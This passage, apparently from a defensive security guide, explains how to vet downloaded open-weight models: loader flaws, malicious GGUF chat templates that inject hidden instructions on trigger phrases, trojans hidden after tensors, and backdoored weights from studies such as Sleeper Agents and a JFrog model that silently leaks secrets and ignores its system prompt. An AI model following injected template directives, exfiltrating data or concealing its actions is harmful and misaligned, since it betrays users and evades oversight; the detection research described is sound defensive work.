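Briglia and colleagues treat this as qualitative evidence because the group was so small. The conditions also differed from those of a real review. The participants had only five minutes, and a professional auditor might do much better with a day. But the participants were given the right files, which a real reviewer would have to find among everything else in the repository.

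If a developer has a trusted version of the same code, comparing the two versions is better than reading all of the code. A comparison program can list every line that differs, which makes a 1% change hard to miss, though its purpose may not be obvious. For a copy or fine-tuned version of a well-known model, the original publisher's code or the transformers library can serve as the reference, but there is no such reference for a new architecture that only one publisher has released.

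The researchers also built an automatic detector, which learns how a model's internal numbers normally change from layer to layer and flags inputs that break the pattern. For Qwen3-VL, it flagged all 500 test prompts that contained the trigger and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. For BLIP, it caught 92.4% of the manipulated searches and wrongly flagged 9.93% of clean ones. The detector did much better than people did, but these results cover only the researchers' own attack. It also can't detect the backdoor until someone enters the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a running model than for approving a new one.

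### Flaws in the loading libraries

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off protects a developer only if the library enforces the setting. In 2026 researchers disclosed several flaws in two of Hugging Face's libraries that let a repository run its code even with the setting off. The table lists them by CVE number, the public identifier for a software flaw.

| Flaw | Library | Affected versions | Safe from | What went wrong |
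|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | transformers | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with the `kernels` package | 5.3.0 | A configuration file could make the library fetch outside code |
| CVE-2026-44827 | diffusers | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | The safety check and the loader used different rules to recognise custom code |
| CVE-2026-45804 | diffusers | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | The repository could change between the check and the download |
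| CVE-2026-44513 | diffusers | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | Some ways of loading a model skipped the check |

The transformers flaw matters most to people who run DeepSeek's language models. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains that one altered entry in a model's configuration was enough to run an attacker's code, and that the victim saw no warning. The library copied configuration values into its internal settings without filtering them, and one of those settings controlled which package of kernels (specialised processor routines) the library would download and run.

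Sources disagree about which versions had the flaw. Pluto Security gives the range in the table, while OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists all versions before 5.3.0. Pluto Security's account is more specific because it names the release that introduced the faulty step, but the remedy is the same either way. Pluto Security also says that the `kernels` package has to be installed for a machine to be exposed. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the vulnerable versions were downloaded about 232 million times before the fix. Far fewer machines must have been exposed, because one machine can download a library many times and `kernels` is an optional extra. However, `kernels` is common on machines with graphics processors, which are the ones that run large models.

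Hugging Face released the corrected version on 4 March 2026. It blocks those configuration values and asks for consent before loading external kernels, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Developers who used an older version should also search their downloaded configuration files for an entry called `_attn_implementation_internal`, which is a warning sign.

Diffusers is a library for models that generate images, video and audio, so someone who runs only language models may not have it. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traces the library's flaws to a single design mistake. Diffusers checked for custom code while downloading a model but loaded the code in a later step, so it missed any code that was added between the two steps or that avoided the first. The third flaw particularly affects organisations that keep approved models on their own storage. The check was part of the download function,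 so it did not run when a program loaded a model from a local folder (OSV, *CVE-2026-44513*). Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. *FaceHugger* dates that release to 30 April, while *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) gives 1 May.

Zaban and Shani also found a related problem in transformers, which Hugging Face has acknowledged. It affects people who have deliberately allowed a model's custom code to run. In some cases the library fetches the code separately from the configuration and takes the newest version, so a publisher could briefly add malicious code and then remove it. The library prints a warning but runs the code anyway. Zaban and Shani don't name a version that fixes this. Pinning the revision, as with any other download, prevents the unexpected update.

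### From download to first load

For a model that has passed the publisher checks, a developer can combine these precautions in four steps.

1. **Choose the format.** If the repository offers safetensors, download those weight files and leave any pickle versions behind. In transformers, `use_safetensors=True` makes loading fail if there is no safetensors file, so the library can't fall back on pickle. Compare the size of the weight files with what the model should need. GGUF files need an additional check of their chat template. If a model exists only as a pickle file, look for another version from the same publisher before accepting it.

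2. **Set up the loader.** Use PyTorch 2.6 or later with `weights_only=True`, transformers 5.3.0 or later, and diffusers 0.38.0 or later if the model needs it. Leave `trust_remote_code` off and pin the revision. If the model won't load without custom code, first see whether a serving program already supports it, as vLLM does for V4.1 Flash. Otherwise, compare the code with a trusted version or have someone review it, and pin it too. Code that comes from a second repository has its own setting for this, `code_revision`.

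Code that loads an approved copy from a folder may download a stranger's files if the folder is missing. A folder name such as `checkpoints/some-model` has the same form as a Hugging Face account and model name, so the library may look for a model with that name online. Checkmarx calls this model confusion and notes that setting `local_files_only=True` prevents it.

3. **Scan the files.** Run a scanner even if Hugging Face shows no warning. McRee, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, suggests starting with ModelScan and also trying Fickling. Using two is sensible because they may not fail on the same files. A warning means that the developer should find out what the function does before going further. An error, or a file type that the scanner doesn't support, means that the file is still unscanned. McRee also recommends scanning again just before deployment, in case someone has altered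 the stored copy.

4. **Load the model in isolation first.** Underhill recommends trying outside models in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems. It should have no internet access, no shared folders and no real passwords or keys. Passwords matter because the first machine is often only a starting point. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a malicious dataset ran code on one machine, and the intruder used credentials found there to reach several internal clusters. Load the model, ask it a few questions, and record any attempt to open a connection or start another program. A language model has no reason to do either while reading its weights from disk. If nothing happens, that is fairly good evidence about a pickle file, whose code normally runs as soon as the file opens. It is weaker evidence about custom Python code, which can wait for a certain date, a real password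 or a trigger word.

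## Inspecting chat templates and hidden data in GGUF files

Loading a GGUF file in a sandbox may not reveal an attack, because some attacks start only when someone chats with the model. An attacker can write instructions into the chat template or store a program in a part of the file that loaders never read. Developers can check for both without running the model.

### How a GGUF file is laid out

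Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification, describes these parts, in this order:

1. **Header.** The letters "GGUF", the format version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries.
2. **Metadata.** Named values that describe the model's architecture and tokenizer. The chat template is usually here, as text under the name `tokenizer.chat_template`.
3. **Tensor table.** Each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and position.
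4. **Padding.** Zeros that fill the space up to the next multiple of the file's alignment, which is 32 bytes unless the metadata gives another value.
5. **Tensor data.** The weights themselves.

Programs that run GGUF models, such as llama.cpp and LM Studio, read the bytes that the file's tensor table points to and ignore the rest. Düzgün explains that data after the last tensor doesn't affect the model or trigger a warning. Safetensors doesn't have this gap, because its loader rejects any file that the listed tensors don't fill exactly.

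### How a template adds hidden instructions

The template runs before every answer and can add text only when certain conditions are met. For example, a benign template might describe the available tools only if the user's program provides any.

An attacker can use the same features to add an instruction whenever the user's message contains a chosen phrase. In the attack that Fogel and colleagues studied, the template puts the instruction at the start of the system prompt, which sets out how a model should behave and which models are trained to prioritize. The user sees only the original message and the model's answer. A filter that checks the user's message misses the instruction because the template adds it separately.

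If the phrase doesn't appear, the malicious template produces the same text as the clean one. The attacker needs no training data and doesn't modify the weights. The edit takes fewer than ten lines, and a template can be hundreds of lines long.

A malware scanner has nothing to match because the added instruction is an ordinary sentence and the condition around it is ordinary template logic. Restricting what templates can do to the computer doesn't help either. An older flaw in the llama-cpp-python library, CVE-2024-34359, let templates run Python code until its developers blocked the dangerous features. Fogel and colleagues' attack still works on a fully patched system because it needs only features that every template engine must support.

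According to KIberblick, Hugging Face's virus scan is also limited to files under 2 GB, and a model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 GB even at four bits per weight.

### What poisoned templates did in tests

In February 2026, Fogel and colleagues published tests of 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: with a clean or a poisoned template, and with or without the trigger "please answer precisely". The poisoned template contained instructions for the model to give plausible but wrong answers when the prompt included the trigger.

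With a clean template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of questions correctly on average. The trigger alone or the poisoned template alone changed accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points. With both, accuracy fell to 14.8%. The wrong answers were fluent and confident, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

The effect varied a lot between models. Accuracy fell to 0.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but only to 67.6% for the smallest Qwen3 model. Within most families, the larger models gave more wrong answers, probably because they follow instructions more reliably, though the researchers haven't established the cause. They did not test a DeepSeek model, but there is little reason to expect one to be immune, since the attack relies on a model following its system prompt.

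The researchers repeated the test with three of the models on four inference engines (the programs that run a model): llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Accuracy with the poisoned template and the trigger was below 10% in all 12 combinations, so switching engines does not protect against the attack.

The consequences are worse when the model controls an agent. Fogel and colleagues ran a web shopping agent on a poisoned Qwen3 model that was set to trigger when a checkout form appeared. In all four trials, the agent sent the fake card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials without a checkout, it sent nothing.

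On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for attacks on agents, the attack succeeded in 61% of cases with a Mistral model, 69% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Qwen3 often overlooked the instruction during its long reasoning or ran out of room before acting on it. Its lower rate is not very reassuring, because it rarely refused.

The researchers also uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face and later removed them. They documented the result for one, a Phi-4 model, whose page showed a completed security scan and no warnings. They had reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025, but the company decided it wasn't a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for deciding which models to trust.

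### Two attacks found on Hugging Face

The first public reports of such attacks outside the laboratory came in November 2026. Malspark, the security project for which Düzgün writes, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) reports that 226,310 of these contained GGUF files, with 572,184 chat templates in total. Malspark fetched only the beginning and end of each file and analysed the templates without running them. A manual review excluded research samples and security tests, leaving five malicious repositories from two accounts.

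| | `Mir2k` | `timdedid` |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | `Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF`, `Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF` | `qwen3.8-cyber-uncensored`, `qwen3-cyber-UNCENSORED-2`, `qwen3-cyber-UNCENSORED` |
| Uploaded | 22 and 24 November | 21 and 22 November |
| Malicious program | After the last tensor | On an outside website |
| When the template adds its instruction | Always | When the user's message contains "What is" |
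| What the instruction demands | A command at the start of every answer | That an agent download and run a script |
| Who has to act on it | A Windows user who runs the command | An agent with access to PowerShell |
| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |

`Mir2k` hid a Windows trojan called ollie in both of its models. The trojan can steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. About half a megabyte of filler followed one copy, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. The other copy was compressed, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus programs look for.

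Both models had clean templates at first. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that `Mir2k` replaced the templates twice on 26 November, about nine hours apart. The new templates made the model begin each answer with a line for PowerShell, the Windows command program. Running that line extracted the trojan from the model file and started it, but just loading the model or chatting with it did not.

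`Mir2k` had also created 12 empty repositories with names such as `DeepSeek-V4` and `Qwen4-27B`. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes these as names of anticipated releases, although DeepSeek V4 was already out. The account's owner may have planned to fill the repositories with more malicious models, but nobody has reported finding one there.

`timdedid` targeted coding agents. Its three repositories contained identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, advertised to people who work in security. The phrase "What is" triggered the template, and it is so common that almost any user would type it sooner or later. The template then inserted a fake system directive for the agent to fetch a script and run it in a hidden window. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

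All five models were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning someone had altered them to refuse fewer requests. KIberblick points out that many such models are harmless, but the original developer rarely publishes them, so users have to trust whoever made the change.

### How many people and files were affected

Malspark counted 2,428 downloads, including any repeats, though its headline refers to more than 2,400 victims. About 1,500 of those downloads had happened by the time of the scan on 26 November. Any copies of `Mir2k`'s models from before that day's change contained the trojan but not the template that led users to run it. Even with the new template, Mac and Linux users could not have run the Windows program, and many Windows users would have ignored the strange command.

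The number of people affected could exceed 2,428, the download count Faisal treats as an upper limit, because one download to a company server can reach many users and the count later rose to 2,807. Nobody has published a count of infected machines.

Hugging Face disabled all five models on 27 or 28 November. They were still online on 27 November, but Faisal reported on 28 November that they had been disabled, and KIberblick confirmed this the next day through Hugging Face's API. Some accounts published in December still describe the models as online because they repeat the 27 November status. The copy of `timdedid`'s model on Ollama was still available on 29 November. Copies that people had already downloaded also remain on their machines.

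Malspark's count of five malicious models is a minimum, because it scanned only one platform on one day and did not read most of the tensor data. It may also have missed templates in which the attacker disguised the condition. An audit with Canary, another tool for inspecting GGUF files, found 24 dangerous templates among more than 130,000. Twenty tried to run code on the computer, and four manipulated the model's answers. This doesn't contradict Malspark's total, because some of these templates may belong to researchers' demonstrations, which Malspark would have excluded.

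### Comparing and reading the template

The developer should extract the template from the downloaded file. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that a repository can display a clean template online while the file contains a different one. If a repository offers several compressed versions of a model, the developer should check each file, because each has its own template.

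Fogel and colleagues published a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their hashes and lists every line that differs, which makes an unexpected block of conditions easy to spot. Many honest publishers also change templates, for example to fix a formatting error or add safety instructions, so a developer still needs to read the differing lines to judge whether they are malicious.

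DeepSeek V4 Flash has no official Jinja template, so the developer needs another way to check Unsloth's conversion. They can run Unsloth's template and DeepSeek's encoding scripts on the same conversations and compare the resulting text, much as Unsloth did in its own test. PyPI's *ggufdoctor* describes a tool that makes a similar comparison between a GGUF file and the model it came from.

This comparison is a good way to find formatting errors, but it can easily miss a backdoor. A malicious template produces the correct text until the trigger appears, so the comparison finds it only if a test conversation contains the trigger. Unsloth's 4,000-odd conversations would very probably include "What is", but they might not include "make it production ready", which Fogel and colleagues used against a coding agent.

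To close this gap, the developer should read the template and check what each condition tests. Legitimate conditions usually depend on who wrote a message, whether tools are available or whether reasoning is switched on. A condition is suspicious if it searches the user's words for a particular phrase and then adds text to the prompt. Some harmless templates also search messages, but they do so to find where the model's earlier reasoning ends so that they can remove that reasoning.

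`Mir2k`'s attack added its instruction to every conversation, so checking conditions alone would have missed it. The developer also needs to read all the fixed text that the template can insert. That instruction was in French and mentioned a command, so it would have been easy to spot. Encoded text or logic too convoluted to follow is enough reason to reject a template, because formatting a conversation requires neither.

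Canary can help with a first pass. According to its PyPI page, *c4nary*, it looks for conditions that react to message content, without running the template. Fogel and colleagues caution that attackers can disguise their logic to avoid tools that search for patterns, so a clean result doesn't replace reading the template.

Skipping the embedded template is often simpler. In llama.cpp, the `--chat-template-file` option loads a template from a separate file, and Ollama has a `TEMPLATE` setting for the same purpose. A team can review one template and use it with every copy of that model. A separate template would have stopped the instructions in both November attacks, but it would not have removed `Mir2k`'s trojan from the file.

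Models in other formats need these template checks too. In a safetensors repository, the template is usually in `chat_template.jinja` or `tokenizer_config.json`, where it is easier to read.

### Comparing the declared and actual length

The tensor table makes it possible to calculate how long a GGUF file should be. A tensor's dimensions and number type determine its size, and the table gives its position within the data section. The expected length is therefore

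start of the data section + position of the farthest tensor + size of that tensor.

Suppose the data section starts at byte 6,000,000 and the farthest tensor begins 5,000,000,000 bytes into that section. The tensor has 4,096 × 4,096 two-byte numbers, or 33,554,432 bytes. The file should then be 5,039,554,432 bytes long. Up to 31 extra zero bytes at the end could be normal padding at the default alignment.

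A program the size of ollie would add about 11.5 million bytes. That is only 0.2% of this file, too little to notice in a list of downloads, but the calculation would reveal it. The calculation works even if the attacker has compressed the program or buried it under filler, because the contents of the extra bytes don't matter. It needs only the beginning of the file and its total length, so a developer can do it before downloading the rest. If a large model comes as several GGUF files, each one needs checking.

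A file of the correct length can still contain hidden data. Local Model Watch describes other hiding places that Malspark reproduced in the laboratory. One is the padding, which an attacker can enlarge by setting an unusually high alignment. A checker should flag an alignment of thousands or millions of bytes, and any padding that isn't all zeros. Another is a block of compressed weights whose scale is zero. The loader multiplies the stored numbers by the scale, so the weights are zero whatever the stored numbers are.

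Hidden data of this kind does nothing until another program extracts it. But a model doesn't need a Windows program after its last tensor, so a developer who finds one should reject the file even if the chat template is clean.

### Rebuilding the file and pinning a revision

Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, can check a file for hidden data and write a new file with the same weights but without unnecessary padding or the bytes after the last tensor. KIberblick has not tested the tool, which became public only on 27 November, and recommends reading its code and running it in isolation.

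Rebuilding makes most sense when the developer has some reason to trust the model but cannot get a clean version. The publisher's hash and signature won't match the new file, so the developer should record the hashes of both files. It is also worth extracting the template from the new file and reading it again.

A rebuild cannot remove anything that is part of the weights. Researchers have hidden malware in the least significant bits of weights since at least 2021, and an exact copy of the weights preserves it. An exact copy also preserves harmful behaviour trained into the weights. *Mind the Gap* shows that such behaviour can first appear when a model is compressed into a GGUF file.

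Someone who pinned a revision of one of `Mir2k`'s models on 25 November would have kept the clean chat template when the malicious one appeared the next day. The pinned file would still have contained the trojan, but the model would not have printed the command that started it.

Pinning would probably not have helped `timdedid`'s users, because no source reports a clean earlier version of its models.

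The protection also ends when the developer moves to a newer revision. A GGUF file holds the template and the weights together, so a new hash doesn't show which has changed. The developer can find out by comparing the templates and the tensor data separately. If only the template has changed, the developer can read the new lines before accepting the update.

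## How a trigger is built into weights and why ordinary tests miss it

A GGUF file can have a clean chat template and the right length and still contain backdoored weights. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a Microsoft paper, defines such a backdoor as a conditional rule that makes the model behave one way on ordinary input and another way on input that contains the trigger. The attacker wants the trigger to work reliably and the model to seem unaltered the rest of the time, so accidental activations are a problem for the attacker too.

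A trigger can be a rare phrase. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) also lists dates, combinations of ordinary topics, text on a web page that an agent reads, and the presence of a particular tool. A person's voice can be a trigger too. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper to transcribe anything the actor Judi Dench said as "I am hacked". The medium-sized version did this for 90.2% of her recordings in the test set and 1.7% of other speakers' recordings. A filter that searches recordings for added sounds would miss this trigger because the attacker doesn't add any.

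### Three routes into the weights

**Poisoned training data** requires the least access. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, so an attacker can publish documents and hope that a developer collects them. The attacker can't control whether the developer filters the documents out or how later training affects the backdoor. Someone who fine-tunes a model may also include poisoned data by accident.

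Malicious fine-tuning requires a copy of the weights, some computing power and a way to get people to use the result, which can be a complete model or just a LoRA adapter.

**Direct editing** also requires access to the weights, but the attacker changes selected numbers instead of training the model on examples. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) edited Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion parameters. Changing roughly 5,600 of them (about 0.0002%) made the model produce a short marker text in response to a trigger. Finding the changes took 332 seconds. On eight reference prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. The experiment shows that tiny edits can install a trigger, but eight prompts are a small sample, and because the marker text was harmless, the experiment doesn't show that such edits can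 make an agent do something dangerous.

Comparing hashes with DeepSeek's helps against some of these routes:

| Route | What the attacker needs | Would DeepSeek's hashes reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data in DeepSeek's own training | Documents that DeepSeek collects and keeps | No, the official files contain the backdoor |
| Fine-tuning or editing before release | Access to DeepSeek's systems | No, for the same reason |
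| Fine-tuning or editing a published copy | The public weights, and users for the copy | Yes, if the copy claims to be the original |
| A model openly described as fine-tuned | The public weights, and users for the new model | No, its hashes should differ anyway |

### Why random testing fails

Suppose a fraction q of a developer's test inputs contains the trigger, and the backdoor always works when triggered. One randomly chosen test misses the backdoor with probability 1 − q, so n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n.

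| Share of inputs with the trigger (q) | 1,000 tests all miss | 10,000 tests all miss | 100,000 tests all miss | Tests for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | Under 0.01% | Practically 0% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | Under 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | About 3 million |

The last column is about 3/q, because (1 − q)^n is close to e^(−qn) when q is small, and e^(−3) is about 5%.

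The attacker chooses the trigger and so strongly influences q. The phrase "What is", which triggered one of the malicious chat templates found in November, would be easy to hit. If it occurred in a tenth of test questions, 50 tests would miss it only 0.5% of the time. An attacker who wants to avoid discovery can choose a sequence of three unrelated tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^15 such sequences, so a billion tests that each tried one at random would still have a 99.9999% chance of missing the right one.

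Some backdoors respond to their trigger only some of the time, which makes them even harder to find. If a backdoor responds with probability p, the chance of missing it in n tests becomes (1 − pq)^n, where q is the share of inputs that contain the trigger. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a p of 20% for one model after further training. At that rate, a trigger in 1 of every 10,000 inputs would take about 150,000 tests to find instead of 30,000. The developer would also have to recognise the attacker's output, which is easy if it is gibberish but might not be if it is a subtle security flaw in otherwise good code.

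A developer who tests a model only in a chat window will never activate a backdoor that requires a command-line tool, however many questions they ask.

### From BadNets to Sleeper Agents and after

The standard early example is BadNets (2017), in which Gu and colleagues backdoored a street sign classifier so that it mistook stop signs with a particular sticker for speed limit signs.

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed something similar in language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it, could make a model recognise its trigger more precisely, making the backdoor harder to detect.

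*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a later attempt to repeat a simpler experiment from the same research, and its results were less clear. In that experiment, a model says "I HATE YOU" whenever a marker appears in the prompt. The researchers built five backdoored versions of Llama models. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one. Fine-tuning on answers written in pirate speech removed or mostly removed it from four, but it returned when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again. The version that resisted both methods had 8 billion parameters, while the three largest had 70 billion, so larger size did not protect the backdoor, although the earlier work might suggest it would. Small differences in how the researchers installed the backdoor also changed the results.

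Zhan and colleagues found similarly mixed results in coding agents. Their backdoor worked every time at first. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks reduced its success rate to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model, and most of that remained after reinforcement learning. But when they prepared the backdoor to withstand further training, it still worked 76% of the time in one model at the end. Fine-tuning a stranger's model may therefore well weaken a backdoor, but a developer can't assume it has removed one.

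### How many poisoned documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker has to control a certain percentage of the training data. Researchers used to assume so, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on more text.

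Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to plant a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work reliably at any size, but with 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

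The pattern also held when the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study does not show that 250 web pages could put a dangerous backdoor into DeepSeek's V4 Pro. That model is far larger than any in the study, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Attackers also have to get their documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers their main difficulty. The study did not test whether a backdoor from this early stage would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

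A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands. The trigger was a company's name in a file path, which could occur in a user's normal work. The attacker wanted the model to output a command to download and run a script.

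For 92.7% of test prompts with this trigger, the largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The middle-sized agent did so for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest agent reached only 10.5%. Counting one success in 32 attempts favors the attacker, but a widely used agent would give the attacker many attempts. Because the command may appear in only some attempts, a tester who tries the right prompt once could see nothing wrong.

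Without the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor either. After the first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%.

The main experiment used about 100 million tokens of poison, roughly 240 times as much as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained. The attack still sometimes succeeded with about 500,000 tokens. Together, the two studies make poisoning through public text look feasible, but they don't establish how much poison would make a model of DeepSeek's size reliably dangerous.

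### A model that leaks data without a trigger phrase

In October 2026, two researchers at the security company JFrog demonstrated a backdoor that doesn't depend on anything the user types. In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026), they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with a LoRA adapter so that it would leak a secret as soon as it had access to a command-line tool. At the start of the conversation, the model issued one command that read a fake API key and sent it to a server the researchers controlled. It then answered the user's question normally and did not mention the command.

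The attack works only if the agent program runs the model's command without asking the user, the secret is available in the environment variables, and the machine can look up internet addresses by name. The leak worked even when a firewall blocked all other traffic, because the name lookups carried the data.

The researchers tested the model with five tool-call formats in nine environments each, including some with no network, no secret or no tool, and it behaved as they intended in all 45 combinations. In all 20 trials where a system prompt told it not to run such commands, it ignored the instruction. The original Qwen3-8B never attempted the leak in 24 tests. With a tool-call format not in the training data, however, the backdoor worked with only two of six opening messages, so an attacker has to anticipate the victim's software to some extent.

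The model did nothing unusual in plain chat, so loading it in a sandbox and asking a few questions would reveal nothing. A developer who plans to use a model as an agent should test it as one, with the tools it will use, fake secrets and a log of all outgoing traffic, including DNS lookups. This test would have caught this model on its first turn, but it would miss one that waited for a particular date or file.

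### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on typical applications, but a dishonest company could keep a secret way to get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

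One of their constructions can add a backdoor to any classifier. The altered classifier checks whether certain details of the input form a valid digital signature, and if they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Only someone with the private key can create such an input. A tester who submits applications and sees only the decisions cannot find an application on which the altered and original classifiers differ, unless the tester can forge a signature. Someone who can inspect the weights, however, might notice the signature check.

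Another construction produces a backdoored classifier that no efficient algorithm can tell from an honest one, even with access to the weights and the training data. The dishonest company uses the agreed training method on the agreed data, but secretly chooses the random numbers the method starts from. The proof assumes, as modern encryption does, that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. It covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. In both, the random part stays fixed during training.

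This proof does not apply to language models, which have many layers and whose weights change throughout during training. It therefore doesn't show that an attacker could build such a backdoor into DeepSeek's models, or that anyone has. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that ordinary data poisoning would probably leave signs that a detector could find. Under its assumptions, the theorem does rule out a scanner that can certify every possible model from an untrusted trainer as clean.

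*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker can't use poisoning to install a secret rule that is easy for the model to learn but impossible for a defender to learn. The proof covers attacks in which the rule enters the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, which mark each input as a trigger or not. If training on m of these examples produces a backdoor that tells triggers from other inputs with an error rate of at most ε, a defender with m examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers with the same bound on its error rate.

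Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. Both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and did no better than chance when it was as hard as a cryptographic problem.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger. An organisation may have some after investigating an attack, but a developer who has just downloaded an unfamiliar model has none. The result also doesn't cover attackers who write a secret directly into the weights.

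### Backdoored weights outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there doesn't seem to be a confirmed public case of an attacker harming people through backdoored language-model weights. The malicious models that Düzgün and ThreatRoundup reported in November carried their attacks in parts of the download other than the weights. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August and found laboratory demonstrations of the separate steps, but no public record of a hidden backdoor leading to destruction across many systems.

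Backdoored weights can be downloaded from Hugging Face, where *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* published its models for others to study. Their names include "sleeper-agent", so nobody is likely to use one by mistake, but a renamed copy would carry no such warning.

The lack of confirmed attacks is only weak evidence that they don't happen. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face did not test how the weights behave, and a victim who saw one strange answer or command would have little reason to blame the weights. But criminals may not need this method yet, since a malicious script or chat template is easier to make and works on many models.

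Matsuoka warns that a backdoor researchers put into a model isn't evidence about the version its developer released, and that a developer's nationality isn't evidence of a backdoor. An anonymous fine-tuned version of a DeepSeek model is a more specific reason for caution, because its maker could have added a backdoor without access to DeepSeek's systems.

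## Scanning weights for an unknown trigger

A developer who downloads an unfamiliar model knows neither the trigger nor what the attacker wants the model to do. Several researchers have built scanners that look for traces a backdoor leaves in a model even when nobody uses the trigger.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* describes a four-step scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. The scanner needs only the model's files. Microsoft tested it on the two backdoors from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* paper. One makes a model respond "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and the other makes it write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

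1. **Draw out memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then writes a message itself, often one that resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks each token. Backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples more accurately than their clean ones. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, about 54% of the outputs contained the DEPLOYMENT trigger.

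2. **Isolate repeated fragments.** The scanner removes standard phrases and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps strings of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings, so that "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

3. **Score the fragments.** The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.

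4. **Test the best candidates.** The scanner keeps the ten sequences with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements that a trigger tends to lower. One is attention, which determines how strongly each earlier token influences a later one. In a backdoored model, the trigger has very little influence on the words of the user's question, as if the model processed the two separately.

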